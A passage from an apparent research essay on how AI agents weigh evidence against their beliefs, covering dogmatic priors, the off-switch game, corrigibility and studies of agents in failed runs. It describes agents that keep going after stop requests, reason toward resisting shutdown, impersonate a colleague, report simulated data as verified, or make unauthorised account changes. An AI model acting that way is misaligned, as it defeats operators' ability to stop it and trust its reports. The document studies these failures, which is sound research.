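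So an agent can keep a belief despite any amount of contrary evidence from one source without reasoning badly or wishing the belief to be true. Gershman says this requires a strong prior for the central hypothesis and a few alternative auxiliary hypotheses that predict the anomaly almost perfectly. For example, "the monitor is stuck" predicts an unbroken run perfectly, unlike "the monitor is a bit noisy". He argues that many human beliefs have this structure, including stereotypes and conspiracy theories, but says motivated reasoning could explain much of the same behaviour. Testing his account would require measuring people's priors and likelihoods independently, which he says nobody has done systematically.

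An agent may have more than one alternative explanation for the warnings. Suppose it also sees a 1% chance that they concern a different server. If a test shows that the monitor isn't stuck, warnings can raise the probability of corruption only to about 9% until the agent rules out this second explanation. Gershman calls such a set of auxiliary hypotheses a "protective belt", a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, and concludes that persuading someone requires removing them one at a time. The simulation hypothesis can also be an auxiliary, as it was when Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation. It is especially hard to rule out because a good enough simulation would also reproduce the test of the monitor.

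Auxiliary beliefs can make the same warning move two agents' beliefs in opposite directions. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved when this can happen to two reasoners who agree on how every variable affects the others and differ only in their starting probabilities. It requires a third factor that influences the evidence without acting through the hypothesis.

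For the copying agent, the third factor could be where the monitor runs. Suppose that a monitor on a separate machine behaves as before, but corruption usually crashes a monitor on the same machine, which therefore warns on only 10% of corrupted batches but still warns on a third of intact ones. An agent that is 90% sure the monitor is separate will treat the first warning as evidence of corruption, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. An agent that is 90% sure it is on the same machine will treat the warning as evidence against corruption, with a ratio of 0.57. This disagreement disappears as the warnings repeat. By the third warning, the second agent also thinks corruption is more likely than it did at the start, and by the seventh it puts the probability at 18%. If there were corruption, a monitor on the same machine would be very unlikely to warn seven times, but one on a separate machine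 could, and the agent gave that arrangement a 10% chance from the start.

Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Each group became more convinced of its own view. In their model, one reader starts with an 80% belief in deterrence but thinks that most experts disagree and that their bias affects the research. The two studies raise this reader's belief to 88%. A reader with the opposite views goes from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues say only that the experiment can't rule this explanation out. When they chose the probabilities at random, 5 to 12% of cases produced this kind of divergence.

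The defence has a limit. *Rational Polarization* points out that a standard Bayesian's current opinion must equal the average of the opinions it expects to have later. An agent that can predict that the next ten batches will leave it less worried, whether or not the monitor warns, is therefore not updating correctly, whatever auxiliaries it holds. (The paper argues that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but it gives up the standard Bayesian assumptions to do so.)

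### Priors that experience cannot correct

In all these cases, some evidence would change the agent's mind, but no evidence can do so if the agent's prior probability of corruption is exactly zero. An agent that gives every possibility a positive probability can still fail to ever learn that it is wrong, because it never takes the action that would reveal the error.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by Bayesian reasoning over every environment a computer program could generate. For any policy π that a program could compute, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to zero forever. They call this outcome "hell", and they call a prior that makes it very probable a dogmatic prior.

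The proof mixes the hell environment with an ordinary universal prior, in proportions of 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the probability of hell never changes. With ε = 0.01, that probability is about 99%. Deviating from π earns nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. The agent will therefore keep following π if it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so.

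Suppose π is "keep copying". The agent can read the warnings, update on them correctly and come to believe that it is corrupting the data. It will still continue unless its expected reward for continuing falls almost to zero, because it thinks stopping would be worse. It could learn that this fear is unfounded only by stopping. The agent with the possibly stuck monitor has a milder version of the same problem if it thinks pausing for a test is too dangerous.

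Leike and Hutter also show that, for every policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one if the agent has a finite lifetime. Ignoring a thousand warnings is therefore correct Bayesian behaviour under some prior, so an agent's consistency with Bayes' rule is not reassuring by itself. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic prior to other classes of environment. These theorems prove that such priors exist, but they give no evidence that training produces them.

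One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it judges worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, the agent would pick an environment without the hell about once in 100 picks, and could then try something else. Random exploration is unwise if the untested action might destroy a company's records, but pausing a copy or testing a monitor is usually safe.

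### When to stop

Even with a 2% ceiling on the probability of corruption, the agent may still have reason to act on the monitor's warnings, depending on the stakes. Suppose that stopping causes a loss of 1 unit either way, and that carrying on causes a loss of 100 units if the copy is corrupting the data. The expected loss from carrying on is then 100 times the probability of corruption, so the agent should stop once that probability exceeds 1%. Two warnings from the possibly stuck monitor bring it to 0.6% and three bring it to 1.2%, so the agent should stop at the third. An agent that treats the warnings as independent should also stop at the third, even though by the seventh it would put the probability of corruption at 69%, compared with 1.9% for the agent that allows for a stuck monitor.

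| Cost of the harm relative to stopping | Stop above | Independent warnings: stop at | Possibly stuck monitor: stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 5th | Never |
| 50 times | 2% | 3rd | Never |
| 100 times | 1% | 3rd | 3rd |
| 500 times | 0.2% | 1st | 1st |

Testing the monitor may still be worthwhile where the table entry is "never". Suppose stopping means a loss of 1 unit and the harm a loss of 10. After seven warnings, the agent should carry on. But a test has a 1.8% chance of raising the probability of corruption to 69%, in which case stopping would save an expected 5.9 units. The test is therefore worth about 0.1 units, and the agent should run it if the loss from testing is smaller than that.

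Most stops by an agent that follows the 1% threshold will be unnecessary, including nearly 99% of those at the third warning from the possibly stuck monitor. This doesn't show that the threshold is wrong, because missing a genuine problem is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for volcanoes. The 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan killed 63 people, and the paper estimates that acting on a machine-learning forecast would have reduced the losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms.

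The Ontake estimate comes from a single eruption, analyzed in hindsight, and assumes people would have kept responding after dozens of false alarms. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that repeated alerts may make people less likely to comply. They also found that forecasting can cost more than it saves for long periods before a major eruption. Someone judging the policy during such a period would conclude that the alarms were worthless.

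How often real agents stop when they should is an empirical question, and a person's order to stop has an authority that a monitor's message lacks. But for any warning, the rarity of the hazard is not enough reason to carry on. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as stopping, initial odds of 1 to 999 justify carrying on after two warnings but not after a third.

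## When the warning is a person's order to stop

A person who orders an agent to stop may know something the agent doesn't, either about the situation or about what the people it works for want. The order is therefore evidence about whether the agent's action is good, and the agent can update on it as it would on a monitor's warning. Here the update also depends on the agent's prior over what people value and its estimate of how often they give the wrong order.

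The theory described here concerns idealised agents that maximise expected utility over an explicit list of hypotheses. Trained language models may not decide this way, and only experiments can show whether they stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its objective is to maximize the value to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

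A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her input, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, because she blocks the bad outcomes and allows the good ones, and it is worth strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the copying agent is about to delete the old records. It assigns a 90% chance to the company no longer needing them, in which case deletion gains 10 units, and a 10% chance to the company still needing them, in which case deletion loses 40. Deleting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Waiting for a rational operator has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The 4-unit difference is the expected loss that the operator would prevent.

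This works only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch instead, the shutdown would carry no information about U, and waiting for it would never be better than both acting and shutting down right away.

### The two priors behind deference

The agent's willingness to wait depends on how sure it is of U and how often it thinks the operator errs. Let e be the chance that the operator gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. In the example, waiting is worth 9 − 13e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 31%. An agent that is surer of U will wait only if e is much lower.

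| Chance that the company needs the records | Value of deleting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless operator | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The bottom row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that when a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

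An order that has already arrived works the same way. If the operator errs 10% of the time, an order to stop has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the chance that the company needs the records from 10% to 50% for the first agent in the table, but only from 1% to 8.3% for the second. Deletion is worthwhile if that chance is below 20%, so only the first agent stops. In general, an agent that would otherwise act leaves its off switch alone exactly when it expects to agree with an order to stop.

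Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a human whose mistakes depend on the stakes. She lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative is

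Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly her choice responds to U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices track U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. A confident robot (small σ) facing an erratic human (large β) therefore won't wait unless μ is close to zero. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

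AI researchers often use this "noisily rational" model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes as a way to account for people not always making the best choice. In this model, people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. With β = 10, the operator would wrongly stop a deletion worth 10 units 27% of the time, but would wrongly allow one that would lose 40 only 1.8% of the time. Permission would then be much stronger evidence (a likelihood ratio of 41) than an order to stop (3.7). The form of the model is also an assumption, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls it typically unrealistic. That paper solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

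Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human gained the most from the game when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful.

### Learning from orders that may be wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that infers her values from all her orders so far can do better than one that always obeys, because it can correct her mistakes. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right.

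This assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human. The ideal robot weighs her orders against its prior, so if it overestimates how erratic she is, it may give the prior too much weight and ignore orders it should follow. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the values that make her orders most probable without using a prior, avoids this error because misjudging how erratic she is multiplies all of its value estimates by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

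A wrong list of what people care about does more damage. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the human valued ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than blindly obedient ones.

In one of the paper's examples, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features, and the robot values an action by a weighted sum of its scores. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action is never the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the middle action were stopping, the robot would take one of the other two actions whenever it was ordered to stop.

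As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot always obeys but checks whether it would have obeyed anyway. With a correct model, a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with a first order. Frequent disagreement suggests the model is wrong and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot without the trial when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were missing.

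### Repeating the order

Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the trial period can't detect an error that hides the disagreement. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.) If the robot can't tell a better action from a worse one, it will rate its predictions of the human as perfect and pass the test. It will then choose the worse action every time, so it will never shut down when shutting down is the better action.

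In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts the −50 as +54. So in 5% of cases, the robot takes the risky option and loses 50 whatever the human orders, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human has no strategy with a positive expected value. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

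A sign error in the copying agent shows what happens when the order to stop is repeated. Two versions of the agent each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company still needs the old records and a 10% error rate for the operator. One version values deletion correctly, while the other counts deleting needed records as a gain of 40 instead of a loss.

| Orders to stop | Correct values: chance that the company needs the records | Correct values: estimated value of deleting | Sign error: estimated value of deleting |
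|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.95 | 10.03 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.6 | 10.03 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 10.03 |
| 3 | 42% | −11 | 10.03 |

The agent with correct values stops at the third order. If the operator is only repeating one judgement, the later orders add less evidence, as with repeated warnings from a monitor that may be stuck. The agent with the sign error never stops. It rates deletion as good whether or not the company needs the records, so it treats any order to stop as a mistake that is equally probable either way, which gives each order a likelihood ratio of 1.

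If this agent also learns how reliable the operator is, each order to stop makes it trust the operator less. If it starts with an estimated operator error rate of 10%, weighted as ten observations, its estimate rises to 55% after ten orders because it counts each one as a mistake. It would then treat an order to stop some other job as slight evidence for continuing. Its apparent low opinion of the operator would come from a wrong belief about something else, as with Gemini 3 and the date.

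Carey considers several repairs. If the robot is hard-coded to shut down on command, the human can order the safe option, which the working robots take, and shut down the faulty ones. This strategy is worth 0.9, but a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robots shut down. Giving a robot the reward it would otherwise have received makes it indifferent to shutdown, so it will avoid the switch for any small gain. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the system should have no incentive to remove this module even if the system's prior and reward function are wrong.

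### Fully updated deference

Deference based on uncertainty can also disappear as the agent learns. The essay *updated deference* argues that, instead of accepting shutdown, an agent unsure of its goal would do better to keep running, learn what it can from people, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

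*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an agent that thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If the agent guesses, or makes half of each, it achieves half of the maximum value on average. If people left to themselves would achieve 70% by the agent's standards, it prefers to let them switch it off rather than do either. But it can achieve nearly 100% by refusing to be switched off, finding out which of the two people want, and making that. This is harmless if people do want one of the two, but disastrous if they want neither.

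Preventing the agent from learning doesn't restore deference. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about the true goal, the agent has no reason to expect them to serve that goal well. If no observation could settle the remaining uncertainty, the agent averages over the possible goals and pursues the average as though it were the known goal. Such uncertainty can persist even when the person is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal under two goals, seeing a person choose it can leave an observer uncertain which goal she has.

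The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, answered the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He argued that the agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability, which a designer should avoid. While still uncertain, the agent would act cautiously and ask permission, even to continue observing if that could do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line. Russell added that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably still do far better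 than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops investigating when more information isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before the agent is certain. He expects that, by then, the average goal under any learning rule people now know how to state would be far from human values. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people wanted but still wouldn't let them correct it, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

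The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent's model of human values can be wrong in a way that evidence never corrects. Russell advises keeping the prior broad, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that a model with extra features is safer than one with missing features. But Carey points out that Bayesian reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, so a real system would need approximations that may leave out people's actual values. The agent's uncertainty gives the weakest protection in that case, which is also when people most need the off switch.

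### Obedience that does not rest on an estimate

One alternative is to make the agent obey regardless of what it thinks of the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Waiting for the human adds α₁ to the total, and acting without her subtracts α₁. This difference of 2α₁ is more than the agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so it waits no matter how often it thinks she is wrong. An agent with a sign error only in its task score would therefore also wait for permission.

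Such an agent also obeys mistaken orders. If the chance that the company needs the records is the original 10% and the operator is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2.5 units and deleting at once is worth 5. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction and still do net harm. Nayebi's guarantee of a benefit holds only if the human reliably stops actions that she should expect to be harmful, and it weakens as errors in the learned scores grow.

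Other proposals don't require the agent to be uncertain about human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to serve a human's utility function, which nobody knows how to ensure, and proposes a method for making an agent accept correction whatever its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is less pessimistic about ordinary agents, arguing that an agent that cares about people's preferences will treat an order as a credible signal and will also care about the disobedience itself. Both reasons to obey could fail if the agent is wrong enough about those preferences.

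Anthropic takes a similar approach to Nayebi's in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriately authorised people who tell it to stop, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because imperfect training may have given it mistaken views or harmful values. Claude may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. An agent that did follow this rule would stop whether or not it believed the order was right, so observers could not infer anything about its prior from the fact that it stopped.

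## How often agents act on evidence that they are wrong

When trained agents fail at ordinary tasks, evidence of the mistake often appears in the transcript well before the end. An agent can fail to act on this evidence in three ways. Suppose the copying agent's monitor prints its warning among hundreds of lines of other output. The agent may not notice the warning, in which case its failure to respond doesn't show how strongly it held its prior. It may notice the warning but dismiss it, perhaps because it has a low prior for corruption or distrusts the monitor. Or it may accept that the data are probably being damaged but not change course, in which case the fault lies in how it turns beliefs into actions.

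### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. (In the remaining run, the evidence presumably never reached any agent.)

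These figures describe only failed runs, and an agent that notices a mistake and corrects it will often succeed. Suppose agents act on contrary evidence half the time, nine in ten of those runs succeed, and all the other runs fail. Of 200 runs with such evidence, 110 would fail, and agents would have acted on the evidence in 10 of those, or 9%. The 10% that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with agents that act on contrary evidence half the time. The 72% is also a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often contrary evidence turns up in successful runs.

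The researchers drew the runs from two public collections and had the budget to annotate 96 out of 203. They left one of these out of the figures here because its answer was correct. They annotated the first batches instead of a random sample, but they had grouped the runs into batches by length, which gives no obvious reason for bias. A greater weakness is that a Claude model did the annotation and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators on these categories. The model had also read each run to the end, so it may have recognised contrary evidence that looked harmless at the time.

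The categories only roughly match the three kinds of failure. The 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence look like failures to notice, but a model can register something without writing about it, as Anthropic found with suspicions of being tested. In some of the 19 runs with an acknowledgement, agents accepted the evidence but did not change course. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the mistake first appeared, so the agents did not have to give up a belief they had formed during the task, though a prior from training could still have outweighed the evidence.

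Even when agents responded to a problem, they usually kept the mistaken belief. In 34 runs, they retried, made a new plan or responded in some other way, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the underlying belief, so the same loop returned in a different form. For example, the copying agent might react to each warning by sending smaller batches while still assuming that the new server could read the old file format.

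Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The silence was evidence that the message had not reached Turner. If the agent had started with a 1% probability that this had happened, and thought a delivered message had a 10% chance of an answer on each turn, 81 silent turns should have raised that probability to 98%. But the wait lasted only about 22 minutes, and a busy colleague can easily take that long, so an agent that measured the silence in minutes would have had much less reason to worry. The agent in the study had better evidence from two earlier observations that showed what had gone wrong, but it used neither.

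An agent can fully understand a request to stop and still carry on, because the request isn't a factual claim. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that in a test by the security lab Irregular, agents in a setting with few safeguards continued after several such requests in most runs.

### A solution in plain sight

Researchers can study attention more directly by planting the information themselves. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For three models, they then counted how often the solution appeared in an agent's input and how often the agent opened or used it.

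| Benchmark | Solution appeared in the agent's input | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

In AppWorld, one command returned the complete solution to the task and was documented as doing so. This documentation appeared in 97.5% of runs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which used the command in 0.5% of runs.

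Unlike a warning, a solution doesn't show the agent that it is wrong. An agent may also notice a solution and decline to use it for good reasons, since using it could be cheating and an unexplained file could be out of date or a trap. But the rates also changed with factors unrelated to whether the solution was genuine or legitimate. In every configuration tested on SWE-Bench Verified, agents that had seen the solution were less likely to open it if they also had a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool triggers a learned routine, which the agent follows without first examining its surroundings.

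More reasoning had the opposite effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Both results suggest that the cause is attention and habit more than a prior about planted files. But on AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every effort level, so inattention may not fully explain the behavior there.

Some of the habit comes from training. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld tasks with planted solutions. The specialised copy solved more tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, it solved slightly fewer (66% against 69%). Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to have made its usual approach more effective but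 its behaviour less varied. These open models are now behind the best available, and newer models may use planted solutions more often.

### When a prior is at work

A better test for a prior is to change what an agent expects and see whether its response to the same kind of evidence changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes close to this with agents that analyse scientific data. The researchers altered the data, sometimes to support a different answer, and found that agents often ignored the change. But when the agents' accuracy without any data fell towards chance, the same agents followed the altered data. An agent that wasn't reading the data should have failed in both cases, so the agents probably ignored the evidence because of a prior.

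An agent that follows Bayes' rule can produce this pattern. Suppose the altered data have a likelihood ratio of 10 against the familiar answer. An agent that starts 98% sure of that answer will still be 83% sure and will keep its answer, while one that starts at 50% will drop to 9% and change its answer. The first agent has taken the data into account, but its answer is the same as if it had never opened the file.

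The researchers also removed the data. Some agents still gave the original answer, but much less often when they could choose "the provided data are insufficient". So some of their apparent confidence came from having no suitable alternative. The usual benchmark score did not reveal the problem and even rewarded it. Nearly nine times in ten, a run that followed altered data scored lower than one that ignored them, so an agent trained on such a score would learn to trust its prior over the data.

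### Settling on a partner too soon

An agent may also never see the evidence that would correct it because it has stopped looking. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model saw both partners' records before each choice. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and choose it nearly every time. In many runs, they settled on the worse partner. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to less-tested options usually came to favour the better one.

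A weak prior with correct updating can also produce this behavior, even though it looks like the result of a strong prior. An agent might start with the prior Beta(1,1) for each partner's accuracy and always pick the partner with the higher estimate. If the better partner gets its first question wrong, its estimated accuracy drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and the agent switches to the other. The agent will return only if the second partner's estimated accuracy falls below 1/3. If the second partner is right half the time, there is a 62% chance that this never happens, however long the game lasts.

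Such an agent no longer collects evidence about the better partner, so it isn't ignoring any, just as an agent that never stops can't learn whether stopping is safe. A researcher could test whether the models also held their beliefs too strongly by showing them new successes by the neglected partner and seeing whether they switched.

The consequences in this game were small, because choosing the worse partner throughout loses an average of only five correct answers in 50. But the habit may be hard to remove by instruction. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, models told to balance exploring with using what they knew often did worse than choosing partners at random.

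### Correction by a user

People can supply the contrary evidence that an agent fails to look for, but they can also be wrong. An agent that gives way to every objection will abandon its correct answers as well as its mistakes. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how models respond to both valid and mistaken objections. They selected questions that a model answered consistently, whether correctly or incorrectly. A simulated user then pressed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

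Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, turns these into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model's concessions distinguish right users from wrong ones. Bias, c, measures its general reluctance to give way, and is negative for a model that gives way readily. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0. A model that gives way to 95% of right users and 70% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.1 and a c of −1.1. The second model corrects more of its errors, but its concessions depend less on whether the user is right.

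GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 53 to 97% of conversations, with a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong.

A model's bias does not directly reveal its prior about users. If it gives way whenever doing so minimises its expected loss, then

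c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the prior odds that the user is wrong, multiplied by how bad it is to give way to a wrong user compared with resisting a right one. A negative c may mean that the model assumes users are usually right, or that its training made contradicting them costly, the same ambiguity as in the copying agent's decisions.

When users cited a textbook, which the models couldn't consult, five of the seven models became more likely to give way. Four became worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Stronger wording made little difference, except that the two GPT-6 models gave way less. Models were most likely to give way at the first objection. They may have treated later objections as copies of the first, but a conversation reaches a third objection only if the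 model has already held out twice, so the model may have been less likely to give way from the start.

Basta and colleagues then instructed three models to change an answer only if rechecking it or verifiable facts supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving way to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. The rates under the instruction, 11% and 38%, imply a d′ of only about 0.9. The instruction mainly raised the threshold for giving way.

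Whether a model gave way in an argument did not predict whether it would give way when taking actions. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the authorised requests. The models had a rule and a reliable signal of when it applied, so they didn't need to estimate whether the user was honest. Ministral 3B, however, made 58 unauthorised changes, 45 of them after the user had claimed authority.

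### How one model can be stubborn and easily swayed

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same models sometimes updated too little and sometimes too much. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked again. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it, and when the answer was hidden, Gemma had no access to it.

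When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37% and change its answer. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should. When its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma usually switched answers even if the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

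Gemma changed its mind less often when it could see its first answer (13.1% of cases) than when it couldn't (32.5%). Seeing the answer gave it no new information but raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. Going from 75% to 96% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, so Gemma was in effect treating its own answer as new evidence that the answer was correct. Kumaran and colleagues had measured Gemma's initial confidence separately, so a strong prior can't explain the increase. The tendency to keep the answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model.

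The two errors partly cancelled when Gemma was shown both its own answer and an objection. Its final confidence was then about 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when its answer was hidden. A test that used only ordinary conversations, where a model's earlier answers stay visible, would have made Gemma's updating look nearly correct. GPT-4o showed the same two errors. All of these models are old, though, and the GPT-6 results suggest that newer ones may be harder to sway.

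The source of evidence may matter in a long task, as its layout did in the coin experiments. The agent's context is full of its own plans and conclusions, which may raise its confidence, just as seeing its own answer raised Gemma's. The agent can easily overlook contrary evidence in a tool's output, whereas a user's objection is addressed to it and calls for a reply. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may also have made models too deferential. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents taking consequential actions sometimes went ahead when the researchers withheld decisive supporting evidence. The agents responded more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence alone.

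Suppose the copying agent keeps working through seven warnings, then stops when its operator asks, "Are you sure?" A low prior for corruption can't explain this by itself, because the operator's question has to overcome the same prior. The question may have added enough evidence to the warnings to make the agent stop, or the agent may have ignored the warnings and deferred to the operator. Asking the same question in a run without warnings would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent stops there too, the warnings probably contributed little.

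## Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

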